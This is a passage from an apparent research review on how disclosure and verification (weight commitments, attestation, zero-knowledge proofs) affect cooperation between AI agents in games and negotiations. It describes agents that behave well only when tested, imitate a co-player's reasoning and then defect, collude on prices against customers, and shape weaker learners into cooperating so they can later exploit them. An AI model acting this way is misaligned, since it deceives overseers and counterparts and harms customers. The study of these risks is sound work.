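The programs used their opponent's code most in the first of the ten games, and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to the opponent's moves and don't need its code. The agents themselves still took the code into account between games. GPT-4o classified only about 10% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

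It is therefore unclear how much the transparency contributed. In a ten-round game, programs can reciprocate by responding to each other's earlier moves, which they could do even if the code were secret. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma would be a better test, because a program could reward cooperation only by reading or simulating the other program's code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated what would happen if the more successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, agents told only to maximise their score took over the whole population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable.

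### Strategies written in plain language

Programs have often been bad at analysing other programs. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The three best programs did not use this code and played randomly. Glass replaced code with strategies written in ordinary prose, which a language model can interpret.

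In Glass's game, one player has 60 units and either shares them equally with the other or takes everything. A language model makes this decision by reading both players' strategies and applying the first player's. Each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself, for 81 decisions.

A strategy called Mirror, which shares only with those who would share with it, scored highest at 59.1. A strategy that always shares scored 48.1, and one that always takes came last with 40.4. Claude Opus 4.6 made the original decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 with 78. The disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether a strategy counts as reciprocal.

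This agreement suggests that language models can read short, honest strategies much more flexibly than a copy test can. But when Mirror plays Mirror, the text is consistent with both sharing and taking, just as the recursion was consistent with any value of *c* when *s* was 1. The model that applied the strategies chose sharing. Glass notes that this choice reflects that model's disposition and not the strategy, so two companies whose own models interpreted the same text might not end up sharing.

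The payoffs also favour sharing. Glass assumes that each additional unit is worth less to a player than the one before, so sharing lowers the sharer's payoff by 0.68 and raises the other player's by 3.43. A strategy can therefore share with five others and still come out slightly ahead if only one of them shares in return. If every unit were worth the same, sharing would take as much from one player as it gave the other, and the two would have nothing to gain jointly from cooperation.

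Players in this game had to follow the strategies they published, because the judge applied the published text. An AI agent's description of its own strategy would not guarantee that the agent follows it.

### Similarity as a substitute for code

An agent may be able to cooperate without knowing the other agent's strategy if it knows that they tend to make similar decisions. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar their co-player was to them, from 0 to 100%, before a single-shot prisoner's dilemma.

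They also describe how such information could make cooperation rational for a selfish agent. Suppose Alice believes that if she switches from defection to cooperation, Bob will make the same switch with probability *b*. With LOLA's payoffs, her switch lowers her payoff by 1 and Bob's possible switch raises it by 2*b* on average, so she expects to gain if *b* is above one half. This reasoning treats Alice's choice as evidence about Bob's. Many decision theorists reject it, because her choice does not cause his.

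When given no information about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine cooperated more as the stated similarity rose, and switched to full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but not at all at 100%. The researchers took only ten samples of each decision, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

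A company trying to predict whether such agents would cooperate would therefore need to know which models they used and how similar the agents were. The similarity information only had to be believable, not accurate. Some models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, responded even to scores that were random noise.

In another experiment, the models judged for themselves how similar they were to their co-player after reading its answers and reasoning. They cooperated more consistently than when given a score calculated in advance, but they systematically rated other models as highly similar to themselves. An agent might exploit this by imitating another's style of reasoning and then defecting. In Chicken, the stated similarity made a difference mostly when it was low.

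## Could disclosure be made trustworthy, and would principals want it?

In Hutter's and Glass's games, players always followed the policies they disclosed, but a real company could describe one agent and run another. If Bob's developer wants Alice's developer to rely on a disclosure, it has to back up three separate claims:

- **These weights are running.** The model that Alice's developer read or tested is the one that negotiates with Alice.
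- **This is the objective.** Training rewarded what the developer says it rewarded, and the agent's present instructions are the disclosed ones.
- **Future updates will follow the stated rule.** The next version will come from the kind of data, reward and step that the developer describes.

A developer can produce evidence about a model's present weights and past training, but not about an update that hasn't happened yet. It can only promise to follow its update rule, and it may later have good reasons to break that promise. Cursor, for example, changed Composer's reward when the model learned bad habits, which it could not have done if it had bound itself to a fixed rule.

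### Committing to the weights

A cryptographic commitment has two phases, as *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) explains. The sender first sends a message that fixes a value without giving any information about it, and later reveals the value in a way that guarantees it is the original one.

A developer can use a Merkle tree to commit to a model's weights. The developer divides the weights into blocks and computes a short fingerprint of each, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left. Changing any weight changes this last fingerprint, which the developer publishes. To prove what one block contains, the developer reveals the block and one neighbouring fingerprint from each level of the tree, about 30 in total for a billion blocks.

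A plain tree of this kind doesn't fully hide the weights. If Bob runs on an unmodified open-weight model, anyone can compute that model's fingerprint and see that it matches Bob's. Hiding commitments prevent this by adding randomness.

The commitment proves that the developer fixed these weights at a certain time, but not that they are running now or that anyone has ever run them.

### Hardware that reports what it runs

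A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the computer's own operator cannot read or alter. When the environment starts, the processor takes a fingerprint of the software being loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This process, called attestation, lets a remote party check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the expected one.

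*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to what the software does. Its system also takes fingerprints of the inputs and outputs, so a signed report can state that a certain fine-tuning run used a certain data set and produced certain weights. The system can cover a chat session in the same way. It slowed common operations by less than 11% on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor.

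The protected mode itself also slows computation little. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work with the protection on and off. With it on, a model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four graphics processors and about 3% slower on eight. Training on eight was 10 to 13% slower, and poorly configured software was 30 to 40% slower. Asad and Grunseid work at the company Confidential.ai, and they measured speed but did not test whether the protection holds.

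*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that such protection did not yet work across several graphics processors. Asad and Grunseid's results show that it now does, but all eight of their processors were in one machine. Training a frontier model takes hundreds or thousands of processors, so attestation currently suits a running agent or a small fine-tuning run better than the original training.

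Attestation also requires trust in Intel and NVIDIA. Chantasantitam and colleagues treat physical attacks on the hardware and side channels (leaks through things like timing) as out of scope. Confidential computing usually protects a customer from the machine's operator. In a disclosure between rivals, the operator is the suspected party and has the machine in its own building. The rivals could reduce this risk by running their agents in a data centre that neither controls.

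### Proving where a reply came from

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the committed model produced a given reply, without revealing the weights or relying on a chip maker. The developer writes the model's computation as equations between whole numbers, commits to the weights and intermediate results, and proves that all the equations hold.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main techniques. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol tests such a sum in rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random number, the prover answers with a short formula, and the number of remaining terms halves. A sum of 4,096 terms therefore takes 12 rounds, and a prover that started from a false total almost certainly fails one of them. For functions that are hard to express as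 sums, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

These proofs became much faster in 2026. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves replies from models with about 32 billion parameters. FlashProve, a prototype by Anthropic and several partners, handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. The table compares them with zkLLM, a system from 2024. Each system ran on a single graphics processor, but the three processors were of different types.

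| System | Model size | Tokens proved per second | Size of a proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2.6 | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion (16 billion in use) | 110 | 19 MB | Yes |

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the model. Its one-off commitment to the weights takes about 39 minutes and serves roughly 16 million requests. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the reply, and Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. That would add very little to the price of a $900 laptop, so cost alone no longer rules out proofs for a short negotiation.

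The remaining limits are more serious. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context. Solberg notes that, by default, each proof checks only one token and a truncated reply passes as a complete, shorter one. Sable covers the whole reply and takes part of its randomness from the client, so Bob's developer can't generate many replies and send the one it likes best. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

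Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. A proof about the whole-number version doesn't guarantee what the original would output, so a company would have to negotiate with the whole-number version.

A valid proof also doesn't verify the agent's instructions unless it covers them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs that cover a system prompt without disclosing it. Such a proof could show that the same secret instructions applied throughout a negotiation, but not that they were fair. Song, an independent researcher, tested the method mainly on small models. Generating a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and the argument that the system preserves secrecy is still incomplete.

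Checking only a sample of the computation takes far less time than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a complete run of Llama-2-7B, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. However, each check reveals the weights along the sampled path and could miss a small deviation elsewhere.

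### Proving how training went

To prove which objective a model was trained on, the developer has to prove how it was trained. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that this is much harder than proving that a model produced a given reply, because training runs for a long time, each step depends on the ones before, and many steps involve chance. The proof must cover the forward calculation, the gradient and the change to the weights for every step.

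Current systems make this manageable by proving only the training of an adapter, a small set of additional weights like the one used in ShapeLLM. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a proof took 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on adapter size. For VeriLoRA, Xia and colleagues report 122 to 249 seconds per step with models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the training step itself.

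In the five hours between two releases of Composer, a company could prove about 1,070 steps at the fastest of these speeds and 72 at the slowest, or more if it ran several provers in parallel. But Cursor adjusts all of Composer's weights, and proofs of full updates exist only for much smaller networks. One system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an older image-recognition network.

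Even a perfect proof that the training updates were computed correctly would not establish what the objective was. A negotiating agent's reward depends on how customers and other agents responded, so the proof would need honest records of those responses. The developer might also have discarded some of the records, as Cursor once did, which can change what a model learns even if every update on the remaining examples is correct.

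*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests the finished model instead of verifying its training history. The developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test inputs, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets on them. Because the commitment comes first, the developer cannot tailor the weights to the test. One test of 512 tokens took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, counting only the operations that the prototype covers. The proof shows how the model scores on those inputs, but not what its training rewarded.

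### Relying on a promise about future updates

A proof of training exists only after the training step. Bob's developer can promise to publish one with every release, which would let Alice's developer detect a broken rule but not prevent it. Bob's developer could also retire Bob and continue with a new agent not covered by the promise.

How much this matters depends on what Alice risks before she finds out. In the ultimatum game from the second section, the shaping responder gained 0.83 if the proposer learned as assumed and lost 0.32 if it didn't learn at all. If those are the only two possibilities, shaping pays on average once the responder gives the proposer's statement a probability above 28%:

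0.83p − 0.32(1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.28

If the alternative is an insured proposer, which lowers the responder's payoff by 0.51, the threshold is 38%. In that small example, a disclosure can be useful even when it is far from certain. A responder that receives a proof after each update can also stop shaping after one bad step, which limits its loss.

Bob's developer will keep the promise only if breaking it would leave the developer worse off. The risk of losing future business with Alice may be enough if the two companies deal with each other often. Otherwise they could agree on a contractual penalty, or on a deposit that Bob's developer forfeits if it releases a version without a valid proof. Courts or an escrow service would then enforce the promise, and the cryptography would provide evidence of whether it was kept.

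### Having the weights is not the same as predicting the agent

Suppose Bob's developer discloses everything and Alice's developer believes it. Alice's developer now has billions of weights, but can't tell just by looking at them whether Bob will return a concession. It has to run the model or interpret it, and nobody can yet work out a large model's whole bargaining policy from its weights.

Running the model requires Bob's prompt, stored memory and tools as well as the weights, and each run shows how Bob behaves in only one situation. If his behaviour depends on 40 yes-or-no circumstances, there are about a trillion combinations. Alice's developer can test a random sample, but 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing bad behaviour that occurs in one situation out of 1,000. With Liang and colleagues' method, proving 1,000 test runs of a model with 13 billion parameters would take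 about 36 hours on one graphics processor. The tests must also be hard to distinguish from real negotiations, because Bob could otherwise behave well only when tested. Duclaux and colleagues pointed out this weakness of black-box testing.

However, Alice's developer may not need to know that much. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it mainly needs to know whether Bob's degree of reciprocity is above one half. With 400 tests in which Alice has just cooperated and 400 in which she has just defected, the estimate has a standard error of at most 0.035. This is easily small enough to distinguish a reciprocity of 0.8 from one half, provided Bob acts in the tests as he does in real play.

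### What a principal gains and loses

A principal discloses because a conditional promise is more useful if the other side believes it. Bob may already be willing to return every concession, but this influences Alice only if her developer knows it.

The main drawback is the loss of trade secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs protect the weights, but with limits. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), FlashProve does not hide a model's architecture, and the time taken to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights. A proof that hides the weights also doesn't help Alice's developer predict what Bob will do. It shows that the same model is still in use, but the developer has to learn how that model behaves from tests or a published policy.

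Full disclosure has the opposite problem, because a co-player can use it to exploit the discloser. Piche and colleagues' agent needed roughly 3,200 games to begin exploiting a much larger model. A rival with Bob's weights, prompt and tools could play that many games against a copy of Bob without his developer noticing or charging for them. If the rival also knew Bob's learning rule, it could practise steering what he learns, as M-FOS did with its naive co-players.

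Even the ability to prove something about oneself can be a disadvantage. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses a party that can show evidence about itself to someone who would use it to leave that party with as little as possible. The paper finds that, in some equilibria, the party may do worse than if it had no evidence to show.

For example, suppose a merchant pays $700 for a laptop, and 60% of shopping agents have a limit of $800 while the rest have a limit of $900. The merchant cannot tell them apart. At $800, the merchant sells to everyone and earns $100 per customer, but at $900, it sells only to the 40% with the higher limit and earns an average of $80 per customer. The merchant therefore charges $800, and agents with the higher limit save $100.

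Suppose agents can prove their limits. If those with an $800 limit do so, the merchant concludes that any agent that stays silent can pay $900, and charges it $900. The agents with the higher limit lose their $100 even though they disclosed nothing. In another equilibrium, nobody discloses and the price stays at $800, so being able to prove limits doesn't by itself determine the outcome.

### One-sided, mutual and conditional disclosure

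If only Bob's developer discloses, whether Bob benefits depends on how he plays. In a long repeated game, he gains by revealing that he plays tit-for-tat, but Alice can exploit him if the disclosure shows that he is an unconditional cooperator or a naive learner. In Chicken, he gains by revealing a firm commitment to going straight and loses by revealing that he always swerves when Alice makes that commitment.

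*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no unilateral commitment leads to mutual cooperation in a single-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defection is still Alice's best reply whatever Bob commits to.

Mutual disclosure removes this asymmetry, but the order of disclosure matters. If Bob's developer publishes Bob's policy on Monday, Alice's developer can write Alice's policy on Tuesday to exploit it. The companies can prevent this by exchanging commitments that fix both policies before either is revealed. One company could still read the other's policy and then refuse to open its own commitment. To prevent that, they would need a third party or attested hardware to hold both policies and release them together.

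With conditional disclosure or commitment, an agent binds itself only if the other does too. In a scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2010, each player's commitment specifies its action as a function of the others' commitments, much as in a program equilibrium. Players can also decline to commit and play the ordinary game. Such a scheme protects a company from binding itself alone. But *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects that players have to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that different companies may implement commitments in incompatible ways.

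### Disclosing less

A company can avoid many of these drawbacks by disclosing a short policy for one negotiation instead of its whole agent. For example, Bob's developer might publish a few lines of code under which Bob matches any concession of $10 or more until Friday. The code wouldn't reveal his weights or the lowest price he would accept, and it would no longer bind him after Friday.

Alice's developer can read such a policy in full, and proving that a few lines of code ran correctly should take far less computation than proving that a language model produced a given reply. But the code has to make the final decision. If the language model can override it, the disclosure is again only a description of what Bob might do. The model could still write Bob's messages, and the policy wouldn't stop them from misleading Alice about the goods. Bob also loses the freedom to respond to situations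 the code doesn't cover.

Alternatively, a third party could test the full agent and publish only the results. Bob's developer would either show the tester the weights and prompt, or keep the weights secret and prove the scores, as in Liang and colleagues' protocol. The tester could report how much Bob reciprocates and how he responds to false claims. A proof of inference would then show that the tested model is the one used in the real negotiation. According to Infobae, one use Anthropic suggests for FlashProve is to let independent evaluators confirm that the model they tested is the one on offer.

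When companies that do not trust each other negotiate, third-party testing seems more practical if conversation matters, and disclosing a short policy seems more practical if the deal comes down to a price or a quantity. Either gives the co-player less to exploit than disclosing the weights would. Testing requires a tester that both sides trust and that has no stake in the outcome, as well as new tests after every update.

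### When cooperation harms customers

Cooperation between two agents can be bad for everyone else. Suppose two shops each buy laptops for $700, and 100 customers a day will pay up to $900. If both shops charge $900, they split the customers equally and each earns $10,000 a day. If one shop cuts its price to $890, it wins all the customers and earns $19,000. This incentive to undercut normally drives prices down towards $700.

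If each shop's pricing agent can read the other's policy, it can match a price cut before any customer switches. Both shops then sell at $890 and earn $9,500, so neither gains by cutting its price. This solves the agents' prisoner's dilemma, but the shops' customers pay up to $20,000 a day more than they would under full competition.

Economists have studied this for some time. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review, lists fast punishment and predictable behaviour among the ways pricing algorithms can stabilise collusion. In *Pricing with algorithms* (2022), two sellers choose algorithms that set prices in response to each other. Sellers can revise their algorithms much less often than prices change, so each algorithm works as a temporary commitment. The paper concludes that collusion is inevitable in this model. This is a theoretical result for two sellers, but mutual transparency would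 provide the condition it assumes, that each algorithm responds to the other.

A ban on sharing policies would not be enough to keep prices competitive. Cho and Williams (2024) show in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* that algorithms can reach collusive prices even when each treats its competitor's prices as outside its control and never learns the competitor's strategy. They also discuss a bill proposed by US Senator Amy Klobuchar, aimed at pricing algorithms that use competitors' non-public data. A private exchange of pricing policies between rivals appears to fit that description.

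The objection is strongest when the two principals sell to the same customers. It is much weaker when a buyer's agent and a seller's agent disclose policies to each other, because their agreement doesn't restrict competition from other buyers and sellers. The objection also depends on who receives the disclosure. Cho and Williams argue that high prices alone cannot prove collusion between algorithms, and that an authority would need other evidence, such as inside information about the algorithm. Companies could give a competition authority verified access to their pricing agents while keeping those agents opaque to one another.

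## Is shaping-induced reciprocity evidence about cooperation among advanced agents?

Companies would have more reason to give each other access to their agents if they could expect that access to make the agents cooperate. Much of the evidence that it would goes back to the 2017 LOLA experiments, which tested simple learners in a very simple game.

### LOLA's results in the prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners and pairs of LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 50 runs of each. All the agents had five-parameter policies and exact gradients, so there was no sampling error. The LOLA agents also had each other's true parameters and payoffs.

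| | Naive learners | LOLA agents |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of playing tit-for-tat | 20.8% | 81.0% |
| Average payoff per round | −1.98 | −1.06 |
| Standard deviation of the payoff | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The 20.8% figure makes the naive learners look more cooperative than they were. If a fifth of the pairs had cooperated throughout, the average payoff would have been at least −1.79. One cooperating pair out of 50 would produce the reported average of −1.98 and standard deviation of 0.14. The percentage may instead measure how often both agents do what tit-for-tat would do, averaged over the five situations in the policy. Two agents that always defect would score 20% on that measure, because they both match tit-for-tat only after mutual defection. At most three of the 50 LOLA pairs can have ended in full mutual defection, because four would put the average below −1.06.

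Foerster and colleagues then had agents using the two learning rules play each other. The table gives the average payoff of the agent named on the left.

| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA agent | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A selfish principal choosing between these two rules would pick LOLA whatever the other principal picked. The naive learner also does better when it meets a LOLA agent, getting −1.54 instead of −1.99.

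LOLA's advantage depends on which other learning rules are available. Foerster and colleagues expected someone to find a way to exploit LOLA, perhaps with a global search instead of gradients, unless LOLA was an equilibrium strategy. M-FOS later exploited LOLA using a genetic algorithm, so a principal facing a LOLA agent would earn more with M-FOS than with LOLA.

In the round-robin tournament, LOLA played against two Q-learners, a policy hill-climbing learner, and WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"), which changes its step size depending on whether it is winning. Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma, but a high return can come from exploiting a co-player as well as cooperating with it. The opponents and their settings came from a 2002 paper, and other opponents might have changed the ranking.

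These results might support three claims:

- Selfish learners can reach reciprocity.
- They reach it because they anticipate how the co-player will learn.
- Advanced AI agents will cooperate with one another.

### Selfish learners can reach reciprocity

LOLA's experiments are enough to show that agents can learn to cooperate when each maximises only its own return, since almost all pairs of such agents ended up cooperating.

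Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA often ends in unconditional defection when neural networks replace the five parameters. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) reports that LOLA training was also often highly unstable in a game where agents see a measure of how different they are from each other. In parts of a typical successful run, both players did much worse than they would have by defecting. The run counted as a success because the agents were partly cooperating when training stopped after 30,000 steps, and it would have failed if training had stopped somewhat earlier.

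### Is anticipation the cause?

LOLA's shaping term clearly matters. LookAhead agents, which anticipate their opponents' learning but don't shape it, mostly defected, and in Hutter's transparent games LOLA agents kept cooperating where naive learners stopped.

An agent can take its co-player's learning into account and still fail to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues' shapers kept defecting when their group contained no naive learners. No agent could watch another learn, so its gradient contained no information about the benefits of teaching. With naive learners in the group, all agents defecting unconditionally was no longer an equilibrium, because a shaper could earn more by teaching the naive learners to cooperate.

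Agents can also learn to cooperate without anticipating anyone's learning. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves this for Q-learners that remember only the last round. A Q-learner keeps a table that estimates the value of each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate, then updates that estimate based on the result. In the proof, the two players are copies that share one table.

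An investment game from *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) illustrates the process. Alice and Bob have $2 each and decide whether to put it into a pool, which is multiplied by *g* and split equally between them. If *g* is 1.8, each gets $3.60 when both invest and $2 when neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Investing is therefore the cooperative choice. Suppose each round counts 0.6 times as much as the one before.

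1. Both agents start out defecting. Their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards its true value of 5, which is $2 per round with later rounds discounted.
2. Suppose their initial estimate for cooperating in that situation was 6. Once the estimate for defecting drops below 6, both agents cooperate. They do so in the same round because they share a table.
3. After mutual cooperation they still prefer to defect, so they alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 6.5.
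4. Suppose their initial estimate for continuing to cooperate was 8. When the estimate for defecting drops below 8, they continue to cooperate, and experience raises the 8 towards 9, the value of $3.60 per round.

The result is a policy called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and otherwise defects. Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to agents that occasionally try the other action at random. They also observe the same behaviour in deep Q-learning, where a neural network replaces the table.

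The agents come to cooperate without the anticipation used in LOLA because their initial estimates are optimistic, so they eventually try cooperation, and because they are copies, so neither has to cooperate alone. The dilemma is also mild. An agent that defects against Pavlov gains $0.20 and loses $1.60 in the next round. With LOLA's payoffs it would gain 1 and then lose 1, so defecting would benefit the agent whenever later rounds counted for less. Pavlov is then not an equilibrium, and the proof doesn't apply to LOLA's version of the game.

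*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* found the same dependence on payoffs in simulations, with 1,000 runs for each value of *g*. Q-learners settled on mutual defection only when *g* was low. When *g* was high, they cooperated imperfectly and switched at random between cooperation and defection.

Bertrand and colleagues cite some evidence of this from outside the laboratory, in a study of German petrol stations, where machine-learning pricing tools spread after 2017. The tools raised profit margins only where several competitors used them. This pattern is consistent with algorithms learning to keep prices high together, and ordinary pricing software probably doesn't calculate how its rivals will learn.

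Anticipation is therefore one of several causes of reciprocity. The evidence for it is clearest in games like LOLA's, where the temptation to defect is strong and separate naive learners nearly always fail to cooperate.

### What the claim about advanced agents assumes

To conclude from these experiments that advanced agents will cooperate, one has to add several premises:

- The agents or their developers have enough access to each other. White-box access is rare between rivals, although a company can often practise on a stand-in.
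- The co-player learns from the interaction. Most deployed language models keep their weights fixed between releases, but they do adapt within a conversation.
- The agents meet repeatedly, remember earlier meetings and don't know which one will be the last. A shopping agent that buys one laptop from a merchant may never return.
- Both sides shape. If only one does, the other may be exploited.
- The agents' behaviour comes from this kind of optimisation. A model might instead bargain the way it does because of the text it read, the instructions it received or the character its developer gave it.

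Researchers usually guarantee the first four by choosing a repeated game, deciding which agents learn, and giving both sides the same method. The fifth is true of a small network that starts with random weights, because nothing else could have formed its behaviour.

### The case for relevance

The best argument that the results extend to advanced agents is that reciprocity keeps appearing as researchers remove LOLA's assumptions. M-FOS doesn't need derivatives of its co-player's learning. Meulemans and colleagues' agents see only moves, and Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation without separate naive learners. Language models trained with Advantage Alignment also learned to reciprocate.

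A shared incentive would explain this. If Bob adjusts to how Alice treats him, she can profit by rewarding his cooperation, whether she learns this from a formula, by trial and error or by reading about it. White-box access would then be one way to find an incentive that exists without it.

The pattern also extends beyond games with only two actions. Meulemans and colleagues tested CleanUp-lite, in which two players collect apples that grow more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted. Cleaning the river helps both players but takes time away from harvesting. Either player can also "zap" the other, freezing it for a while. Compared with agents trained with earlier methods, shapers trained in a mixed group divided the cleaning more fairly, zapped each other less and earned more.

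Weis and colleagues argue that language models already have what they need to learn to cooperate, since they learn in context and train on many kinds of tasks and behaviour. If so, ordinary training among varied agents might lead them to cooperate without a built-in shaping method.

A sceptic can answer that the experiments are less independent than they look. They reuse a few games, and the research teams overlap: Foerster and Lu also co-wrote POLA, and Meulemans co-wrote Weis and colleagues' paper. Cooperation also disappears when researchers change the set-up in apparently small ways. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, the whole group of agents defected when the researchers replaced their rule for dividing credit. Weis and colleagues' agents defected when told whom they were facing.

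However, Meulemans and colleagues' theory had predicted that removing the naive learners would lead to defection. Correctly predicting this failure makes the theory more credible than a list of successes would. But it supports only the conditional claim that agents with certain incentives and certain training partners tend to become reciprocal. Whether advanced agents will have those incentives and partners depends on how companies train and deploy them.

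### When separately trained shapers meet

Two companies would normally train their agents separately. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested how separately trained agents interact in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They trained LOLA agents in pairs, then had agents from different pairs play each other.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all these mixed pairs cooperated. This is the best evidence that LOLA agents can cooperate with agents they didn't train with. However, both agents in each pair had learned by the same method in the same game, and Stastny and colleagues assumed that each had access to the other's rewards.

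The agents did much worse in a bargaining game, where players can cooperate in more than one way but disagree about which is best. In this game, two people want to attend a concert together. Each pair of payoffs below lists the first player's payoff first.

| | Second player chooses Bach | Second player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First player chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

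Bach gives the higher total payoff, 5 instead of 4, while Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, 2 instead of 1. Choosing between them with a coin toss that both players can see gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product, another common standard of fairness. A reasonable principle supports each outcome, and Stastny and colleagues call a conflict between such principles normative disagreement.

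LOLA pairs learned to coordinate in this game, but some settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky. When a player who had learned to choose Bach met one who had learned to choose Stravinsky, both got nothing. Neither had tried to exploit the other, and LOLA's formula doesn't specify which concert to prefer.

Commercial negotiation looks more like this game than like the prisoner's dilemma. If a merchant pays $700 for a laptop and a customer will pay up to $900, any price in between benefits both. One agent may have learned that $800 is fair because it divides the gain equally, while the other insists on the usual market price of $750. Each might treat the other's firmness as greed and punish it. Stastny and colleagues observed a similar mistake in a version of the Coin Game. Their agents combined a cooperative policy with a punishment policy, and some punished moves that were meant to achieve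 a fair outcome by a different standard.

Coordination failed less often when agents had several standards of fairness and could switch if the other agent seemed to follow a different one. It then failed only when the agents had no standard in common. But an agent that accepts several standards is at a disadvantage against an opponent that accepts only one, because it ends up with the standard the opponent prefers.

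Agents trained with different shaping methods are even less predictable. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* also paired SHAPER and M-FOS with Good Shepherd, an older method whose agents cannot change their policy during a trial. The table lists each agent's reward per episode in the token game, in the order the agents are named.

| Pairing | Rewards |
|---|---|
| SHAPER and SHAPER | 16.5 each |
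| M-FOS and M-FOS | 16.3 each |
| Good Shepherd and Good Shepherd | 0 each |
| SHAPER and Good Shepherd | 28.6 and 20.2 |
| SHAPER and M-FOS | 7.3 and 5.1 |
| M-FOS and Good Shepherd | 1.4 and 1.9 |

A method's result against itself poorly predicts its result against another method. Good Shepherd earns nothing with a copy of itself but does very well with SHAPER, while M-FOS does well with a copy of itself and badly with the other two methods. These agents trained only against naive learners, so training with varied shapers might make mixed pairs more reliable.

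More shapers don't always help, either. *Leading the Pack* put groups of shapers among naive learners in many-player games. In the prisoner's dilemma, total welfare peaked when about a third of the players were shapers. In Snowdrift, where only one player has to do the work, additional shapers helped settle which naive learner would be exploited. In a Stag Hunt and a tragedy of the commons, which need a majority to cooperate, adding shapers did not increase welfare.

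### Shaping as a model of manipulation

LOLA's shaping term measures a change in Bob's policy only by its effect on Alice's return. If Alice can get a higher return by teaching Bob to accept a bad deal, the same term will push her to do that.

Some of the most successful shapers encourage cooperation and then exploit it. Meulemans and colleagues' agents defected little early in a trial, while a naive co-player was learning to cooperate, and then exploited the co-player towards the end. Agents that used M-FOS's update rule defected from the start and earned less. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, co-players that initially tended to defect needed longer encouragement before the shaper could exploit them.

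This looks more like a confidence trick than cooperation. A theory of shaping would then mainly explain how a capable agent might manipulate a weaker learner, such as an older model whose developer retrains it on its conversations.

However, not all influence is manipulation. Tit-for-tat also changes what Bob learns, but he would still choose to cooperate if he knew Alice's full policy. The same is true of a consistent extortioner, although its terms are unfair. An agent that builds up cooperation to betray Bob later depends on him not expecting the betrayal.

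The co-player's payoff helps distinguish these cases. LOLA's naive co-player averaged −1.54, more than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting, so it benefited from the relationship. The naive co-players of M-FOS and ShapeLLM earned less in the prisoner's dilemma than they could have guaranteed themselves by always defecting, so they would have done better to ignore the shaper.

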